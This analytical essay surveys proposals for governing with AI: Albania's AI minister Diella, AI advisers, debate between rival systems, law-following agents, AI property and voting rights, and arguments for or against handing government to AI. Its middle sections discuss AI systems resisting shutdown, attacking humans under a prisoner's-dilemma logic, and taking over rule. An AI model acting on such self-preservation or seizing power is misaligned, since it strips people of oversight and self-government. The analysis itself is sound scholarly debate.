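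Diella's face is that of the actor Anila Bisha, who is suing for €1 million. Bisha says she agreed to its use for a website assistant but not for a minister. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that a court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let Bisha's case continue.

Prosecutors are investigating the agency that built Diella for allegedly rigging tenders. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone misused Diella itself. But software that cannot take a bribe offers little protection if the people who configure it or write the tender requirements can be bribed. Rama has also moved away from his original plan. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that when he announced a second system, Gjoni, he said anyone with concerns would be able to check the procurement process by hand.

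So far Diella has had the title of minister while people have kept the power, the reverse of what critics of AI government usually fear. The court's reasoning protects officials' authority, and manual checks would give losing bidders information. Nobody will know whether officials can judge an AI system's assessments of rival bids until it starts making them.

### AI advisers for the opposition, courts and citizens

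If only the government has a capable adviser, few people outside it can tell how well ministers are judging the advice. In 1974, during a fight with President Nixon over spending, the US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office so it would not have to depend on the president's figures. AI could give opposition parties, courts and citizens similar help at a much lower cost. They would be better informed and perhaps better able to judge, but an opposition that loses every vote would still lack authority.

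The political economist Andy Hall goes further in *Building Political Superintelligence*, arguing that AI could make democracy work better than ever. Printing made information cheap, and he thinks AI can make it easy to find, analyse and understand. He cites Snyder and Strömberg, who found that where newspapers covered American representatives more, voters knew more about them and the representatives worked harder. An AI delegate could follow school board meetings for a busy parent, apply for benefits she had overlooked, watch how her representative voted and suggest how she should vote herself.

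Hall's own experiments show how far off this is. An AI system's recommendations to shareholders matched those of professional advisers, but slight changes in a proposal's wording could reverse the system's recommendations. In Japan, AI models steered left-wing voters towards the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read far more from the party's website than from established newspapers. When Hall asked a group of AI agents to govern themselves, they expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and got almost nothing done. He considers these design problems and wants to test political agents first where mistakes would do little harm.

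Companies' ownership of AI may be a harder problem to fix. Hall asks what a citizen's AI delegate would do if she told it to file a complaint against the company that made it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if both sides in a dispute have equally capable AI, its supplier can still choose which positions it will argue for. Citizens therefore need to be able to change suppliers, and Hall also wants technical guarantees that a delegate follows its user's instructions. He wants governments to develop such safeguards faster instead of slowing AI down. His optimism rests largely on the effects of newspapers and printing, but publishers could not alter a copy after a reader had bought it, as an AI supplier can alter a delegate already in use.

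### Rival systems that check each other

If a government buys AI systems from several makers, a minister can dismiss one adviser and keep the others. She can also have the systems look for mistakes in each other's work. AI researchers have tested a version of this called debate, in which two systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they could not read. They were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without one. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that software had checked against the story.

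Debate between AI systems works only if a lie is easier to expose than to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that this condition holds. In debates on subjective questions, AI systems argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs. The paper does not establish whether this will remain true of highly capable systems.

In a debate over a budget, entries in the national accounts could serve as the checked quotations. Nothing comparable exists for a ten-year forecast, so a debate would help the minister less in judging it. There is also some evidence that systems from rival makers share blind spots. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially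 similar errors, even when different companies had made them. Agreement between rival advisers may therefore become less informative as the advisers improve.

### AI that has to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, as a conscientious official would. They want to prevent "AI henchmen", loyal agents willing to break the law for whoever controls them. They argue that the law can impose duties on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. If the minister's budget system worked this way, it would refuse to spend money that parliament had not approved, even if she or its maker ordered it to. The proposal would therefore protect the authority of parliament and the courts, and make it harder to carry out a coup with obedient AI.

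Requiring AI agents to obey the law would do little to help the minister judge a budget, which can be legal and still ruin the country. The law can also be unclear when someone has to act. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his government to take over most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no power to do so, but three of the nine judges disagreed. An AI agent that received such an order would have had to guess whether it was legal or wait for a court to rule. If governments let agents act on their own reading of the law, the agents would take over part of the judges' work. Anyone who controlled the legislature could also change the law that the agents obeyed.

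### Citizens' assemblies and Schneier's redesign

The security expert Bruce Schneier questions whether elections are still the best way to connect people with decisions. In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, a keynote speech from April 2023, he describes democracy as an information system that turns people's preferences into policy and then collects feedback on the results. Eighteenth-century countries elected representatives partly because travel was hard and someone had to go to the capital. Schneier thinks the rich and powerful have since become too good at "hacking" the rules, or exploiting loopholes in them. AI could find many more loopholes for them, or slip clauses benefiting a single company into bills. It could also help a minister find such a clause among 40,000 lines before a bill passed.

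Schneier mentions two alternatives without endorsing either. In liquid democracy, people can transfer their vote to anyone they choose, and representatives have as many votes as people have given them. In a citizens' assembly, members of the public, often chosen by lot, study an issue together and agree on a policy. Members have time to consider one question properly, which most voters and many ministers lack.

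AI might help an assembly reach agreement. In a study published in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked small groups of British people for their opinions on divisive issues, and had an AI system draft statements that each group might accept. Participants preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time. But a system that words a group's conclusion can also influence it, so assembly members would also need information from other sources.

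Assemblies also have only as much authority as politicians give them. In 2017 an Irish assembly recommended legalising abortion, and the government held a referendum the following year in which voters agreed. President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 French citizens "without filter", but he rejected some of them and his government weakened others.

Schneier also considers an AI system that would infer its owner's preferences and vote for her thousands of times a day. People form their preferences partly by arguing and negotiating with one another, so a system that bypassed this process might have no settled preferences to infer. Schneier accepts that leaving the hard work of governing to AI might produce better policies, but he wants people to remain engaged in government and in charge of it. He wants them to remember how to run a democracy, even if they forget how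 to drive once cars drive themselves.

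## Sharing political power with AI systems, or handing it over

People who propose bans, vetoes or citizens' assemblies want humans to stay in charge. Some writers doubt that human control can last, and a few doubt that it should. They have suggested living with more capable AI systems under shared laws, letting those systems govern, or making people more capable so that the gap with AI stays small. Some of these arrangements would be much harder to reverse than others if they went wrong.

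### Contracts as a reason to keep the peace

Under current law an AI system is its developer's property. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that this will push humans into conflict with AI systems that plan strategically, can act in the world and have goals that differ somewhat from their owners'. For example, a company whose system shares 40 per cent of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. The first system cannot pursue its goals after a shutdown, so it has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives the company and the government a stronger reason to shut it down.

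Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. The table shows an example with invented payoffs, with the humans' payoffs listed first.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Attacking earns a side 5 instead of 3 if its opponent is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if its opponent attacks. Both sides therefore attack, and each ends up with 1.

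Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of punishment would do little to deter AI systems, because a system that already expects people to shut it down has little more to lose. They add that a right against arbitrary shutdown would also fail, since people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable, and that a court could not enforce a peace treaty, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

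Salib and Goldstein propose smaller bargains, such as people providing computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. AI systems would need the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over harm, which companies already have. If trade would eventually bring each side another 4 as long as neither attacked, peace would be worth 7, more than the 5 from a surprise attack. But a side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking, so the rights would help only if each side believed the other would keep the peace.

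Trade also has to remain valuable. If it brought each side only 1, peace would be worth 4 and attacking would again be the better option. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable for longer than many people think. Mohseni's objection about the cost of the resources people use also applies here. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not solve every problem and that catastrophic conflict could still happen.

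They point to companies as evidence that the law can give such rights to non-human agents with their own goals. But contracts did not keep the East India Company peaceful once conquest became more profitable than trade. It was founded in 1600 to trade, built an army, and by 1765 had won the right to collect taxes in Bengal.

Even peaceful trade could shift power to AI systems. If they began with 1 per cent of all wealth and their share grew in value by 20 per cent a year while people's grew by 3 per cent, they would own half after about thirty years. They could spend some of that wealth on lobbying even if they couldn't vote.

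So far people have tried only very small bargains with AI systems. In January 2025 the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish described offering a Claude model money to spend as it wished if it revealed its objections to a training task. They kept their promise, although it was not legally enforceable.

### A small share of a very large economy

Salib and Goldstein's argument does not depend on whether AI systems can feel anything. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered the possibility that some could in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

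1. Some digital minds might have experiences that matter morally.
2. They might get far more well-being than a human from the same resources, because they could run cheaply, think fast and enjoy more intense pleasures.
3. A policy of maximising total well-being would then give them nearly everything and leave humans with nothing.
4. If digital minds made the economy enormously larger, they could have 99.99 per cent of it and humans could still be very rich on the remaining 0.01 per cent.

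Shulman and Bostrom recommend aiming for such a compromise, which is nearly as good as the best outcome by either side's standards. Whether it would be that good for humans depends on how much the economy grows. If the economy grew a million-fold, humanity's ten-thousandth would be 100 times today's entire economy. If it grew only tenfold, people would have a thousandth of what they have now. Somebody would also have to protect humanity's share from those who owned the rest. Otherwise people, like Hume's weaker creatures, would keep their possessions only by permission.

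### Votes for minds that can be copied

If AI systems owned property and had experiences that mattered, they might reasonably ask for a vote. But their numbers could grow much faster than those of humans, who need about eighteen years to raise a new voter. Suppose a country with 100 million human voters gives the vote to 1,000 AI citizens and all their copies, and each AI makes one copy a month. There would be about 66 million AI voters after sixteen months and 131 million after seventeen, more than the number of human voters.

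Whoever paid for the computers could therefore buy an election, often even if AI systems were a minority of voters. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The original 1,000 AI citizens could have reversed that result if they had all lived there.

One way to prevent AI systems from gaining votes by being copied would be to give a single vote to each lineage, meaning an original system and all its copies. But a developer could train many slightly different systems and register each as an original. If the law required large differences between originals, two copies that had spent ten years in different jobs would have to share a vote even if they disagreed about everything. Identical twins each get a vote because they lead separate lives, and the same reasoning could apply to these copies.

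Humans and AI systems could instead elect separate chambers and pass laws only when both agreed. The number of AI voters would not affect the human chamber, though the AI chamber would still need a rule for counting copies. Cyprus tried something similar in 1960, when its constitution required separate majorities of Greek and Turkish Cypriot members for tax laws. The two sides blocked each other's bills the following year, and the shared government broke down amid violence at the end of 1963. A deadlock might hurt humans more than AI systems if humans needed new laws to deal with AI and the AI systems were content to wait.

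A government could also limit copying. It would have to find illegal copies on computers worldwide, and countries that allowed more copies would have more workers. It would also need to define a copy, since companies already run the same model in thousands of conversations at once. Capping the number of AI votes without limiting copying would be easier to enforce, but whoever chose which copies voted could choose the winner.

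### The case for a better ruler

Some people would rather let AI systems govern than compete with them for votes. In *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) distinguishes this view from "successionism", the belief that AI should replace people even against their interests. Supporters of a handover want AI to rule for people's benefit. Alexander regards the state as a service provider that keeps order, coordinates people and redistributes income. He argues that people would let robots collect rubbish if they did it better than humans, and asks why the president should be an exception.

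Alexander describes five possible arrangements, from weakest to strongest. The first, "Kemalist AI", deals with the danger that rulers with automated workers and soldiers would no longer need anyone's consent. He doubts that dividing command among several officials would help, because they could conspire. He would instead build military AI systems to be loyal to democracy itself, as many human soldiers are.

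The name refers to Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. Turkey's history shows a problem with the idea. In 1960 officers who saw themselves as guardians of his republic overthrew an elected government, and the following year the new regime hanged the deposed prime minister. An army loyal to democracy has to decide when democracy is in danger. The law-following agents that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would have less freedom to make that decision.

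A stronger version would let an AI system run for president. Alexander imagines a candidate that cannot lie, wants nothing for itself and holds opinions closer to the voter's than any human rival's. He thinks rejecting such a candidate would mean accepting all the deaths and poverty that better government could have prevented. Another version, close to the one Schneier considers, gives each citizen an AI representative that votes on their behalf unless they override it. In the strongest version, which Alexander calls "God", people would ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it saw fit, once they had satisfied themselves that it was aligned.

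Supporters of handover also argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less. Mills (2026) attributes a similar view to some Anthropic employees in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, citing people familiar with internal discussions. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a handover of government "a terrible idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He wrote that the case against autocracy applies word for word to rule by AI, even if AI made better decisions. He treats letting AI do particular tasks as a separate question, on which he has mixed views.

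The car analogy works better for such tasks than for government. A passenger chooses the destination, and people agree that crashes are bad, but much of politics is a dispute about which goals to pursue. Alexander also doesn't answer Robert Dahl's doubt about guardians, because he assumes his ideal candidate has the virtue that voters would have to verify.

### Resignation and self-determination

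Some people expect a handover without wanting one. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), Ruxandra Teslo describes meeting an employee of a large AI company who expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. He told her he would have preferred a different outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction more. His remark supports the claim that some developers have accepted the idea, but it comes from a single conversation with an unnamed person and includes no argument that AI would govern well.

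Teslo objects that people would live comfortably in a civilisation they no longer directed. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to this arrangement. She also doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. Her argument about self-determination would still apply if it were, because people can value making their own choices even when someone else would choose better. Alexander could answer that most people have little influence over their governments now. But people can now organise to gain more influence, which they could not do under a permanent ruler.

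On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected a "handover" in an essay quoted by TheWrap. He attacked the "lazy" view that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to build it safely. He wants technology that gives everyone more control over their lives, but he finds it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that Wang does not say whether Meta is on the "default path" he wants the industry to leave. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, complains that Wang offers no solution. Fithian suggests halting the training of new frontier models and negotiating with China.

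Dean Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026) explains why opposing a handover of power to AI may not prevent one. Ball works at OpenAI but was giving his own views. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he expects competition to push companies into leaving decisions to AI. Each step could be sensible, but together they would leave people comfortable but no longer in control. Ball rejects this future and argues that a citizen does not lose standing because a neighbour has better judgement. This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence gives a right to rule, but it does not explain how a company could keep people in charge and stay in business.

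In *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the proposed alternatives to a handover are either worse or too unstable to last. The only one he considers no worse is not building superintelligence. If he is right, Wang's position is inconsistent, because Wang wants both superintelligence and human control. Mowshowitz might be wrong if rival systems or enforceable limits could keep people in charge, but nobody has shown that either would work for long.

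### What consent would require

People normally count as consenting to an arrangement when they understand it, could refuse it and can later withdraw. Rule by an AI system far beyond citizens' comprehension would fail the first condition, and a permanent transfer of power would fail the last. John Stuart Mill thought people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up.

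Something like a handover of power took place in Denmark in 1660. After a disastrous war, representatives of the clergy and townspeople offered the king a hereditary crown. The nobles resisted until he had the gates of Copenhagen closed. Most peasants had no representative at the meeting. Five years later the king issued a law that gave him absolute power and bound his heirs to keep it. Absolute rule lasted until 1848, when Frederik VII gave it up as revolutions spread across Europe, and Denmark adopted a constitution the next year. The transfer was reversible because the kings were mortal and depended on their subjects, whereas an AI ruler with an automated army might be neither mortal nor dependent on its subjects.

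A referendum would include more people than the Danish assembly did. But a 60 per cent vote in one country would not show that the other 40 per cent had consented, let alone the rest of the world. Unanimous consent from eight billion people is impossible. In ordinary politics, majorities can legitimately bind minorities partly because the minority may win a later vote. That reason would not apply if no later vote could reverse the decision.

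People born after a handover of power to AI systems would have had no vote on it. John Locke held that a father cannot bind his children by agreeing to obey a government. Thomas Jefferson concluded in 1789 that every constitution should expire after about 19 years, because he estimated that most of the adults alive at its adoption would be dead by then. James Madison replied that the living also inherit benefits from earlier generations, and that constant expiry would make government unstable. His reply justifies passing on institutions that the living can still change, but gives much less support to passing on permanent ones.

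Refusing to hand power to AI systems also affects people who are not yet born. If human rule led to a nuclear war, they would not have consented to that either. Their lack of consent is therefore hard to treat as an absolute veto on a handover, but it is a strong reason to leave them able to choose.

Irreversibility matters even to someone who cares only about results. Suppose a handover cannot be undone, and continued human government is worth 50, rule by a good AI 100 and rule by a bad one 0. If people had to choose now, they should hand over if they thought the chance of a good AI was above 50 per cent. But if waiting would reveal whether the AI was good and reduce the value of either outcome by 5, they should wait unless they were already more than 90 per cent sure. At exactly 90 per cent, both choices are worth 90. Waiting would not help if a bad AI could behave well until it had power,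 and people might then never have enough evidence to hand over.

### Making people more capable

Mills reports that Elon Musk expects humans to be "like pet Labradors" beside a superintelligence and supports connecting brains to computers so that people keep an advantage. Enhancement could keep the gap between humans and AI small only if it produced large gains for most citizens and continued to improve as fast as AI.

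Embryo selection is the most developed biological method of raising human intelligence. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the embryo with the best genetic score out of ten would add about 2.5 IQ points compared with choosing at random. In 2014, Shulman and Bostrom had estimated a gain of 11.5 points if scientists could predict intelligence from genes much better. Either gain could matter to a family, but neither would enable anyone to follow a 17-million-line proof. Any effect on the electorate would also be slow, because a child conceived in January 2027 could not vote in most countries until 2045.

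Brain implants work on adults but have so far mainly restored lost abilities. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had used one to communicate at 62 words a minute, well under half the speed of ordinary conversation. A faster connection might not make people think faster. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at about ten bits a second, although their senses take in vastly more.

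A more radical idea is to scan a human brain and run it as software. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone is not enough to emulate a brain. If emulation worked, it would bring back the voting problem, since people could copy emulated humans too.

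AI is likely to advance much sooner than human enhancement. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects much faster gains within a year or two, which could soon lead to billions of AI agents better than the best humans at almost everything. Even if this takes ten years longer than he expects, children from embryos selected today will still be in primary school. Enhancement could therefore keep up only if governments slowed AI for decades. It could also divide people, since wealthy families would probably get it first, and an enhanced minority could threaten the rough equality among humans that protects everyone else.

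### What people could undo

Enhancement would leave humans in charge, so they could collectively change course, although individuals might not be able to undo their own enhancements. Surgeons can remove an implant, but nobody can yet reverse an inherited genetic change throughout an adult's body. People with implants would also depend on the manufacturer. When the American company Second Sight stopped supporting its artificial retinas, more than 350 blind people were left with devices that might be impossible to repair.

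Property and contract rights for AI systems would work only if they were hard to withdraw, because a system that expected people to cancel its rights next year would have a reason to attack this year. Governments could still begin with small, fixed-term contracts and see whether both sides kept them, but they would have to do this while AI systems were weak enough for people to survive a broken contract. Voting rights would be harder to withdraw than contracts, because AI systems could vote against losing them.

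A handover with an expiry date would still be irreversible if the new ruler controlled the renewal. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws for four years. By 1937 the only members left were ones Hitler had approved, and they extended it. Alexander's AI president would be easier to remove than his godlike ruler, as long as elections continued and someone enforced the result. Under "Kemalist AI", the military AI systems would do the enforcing. He ranks that arrangement as the weakest of his five, but it may be one of the hardest to reverse, because if those systems misjudged what democracy required, no human army would be left to overrule them.
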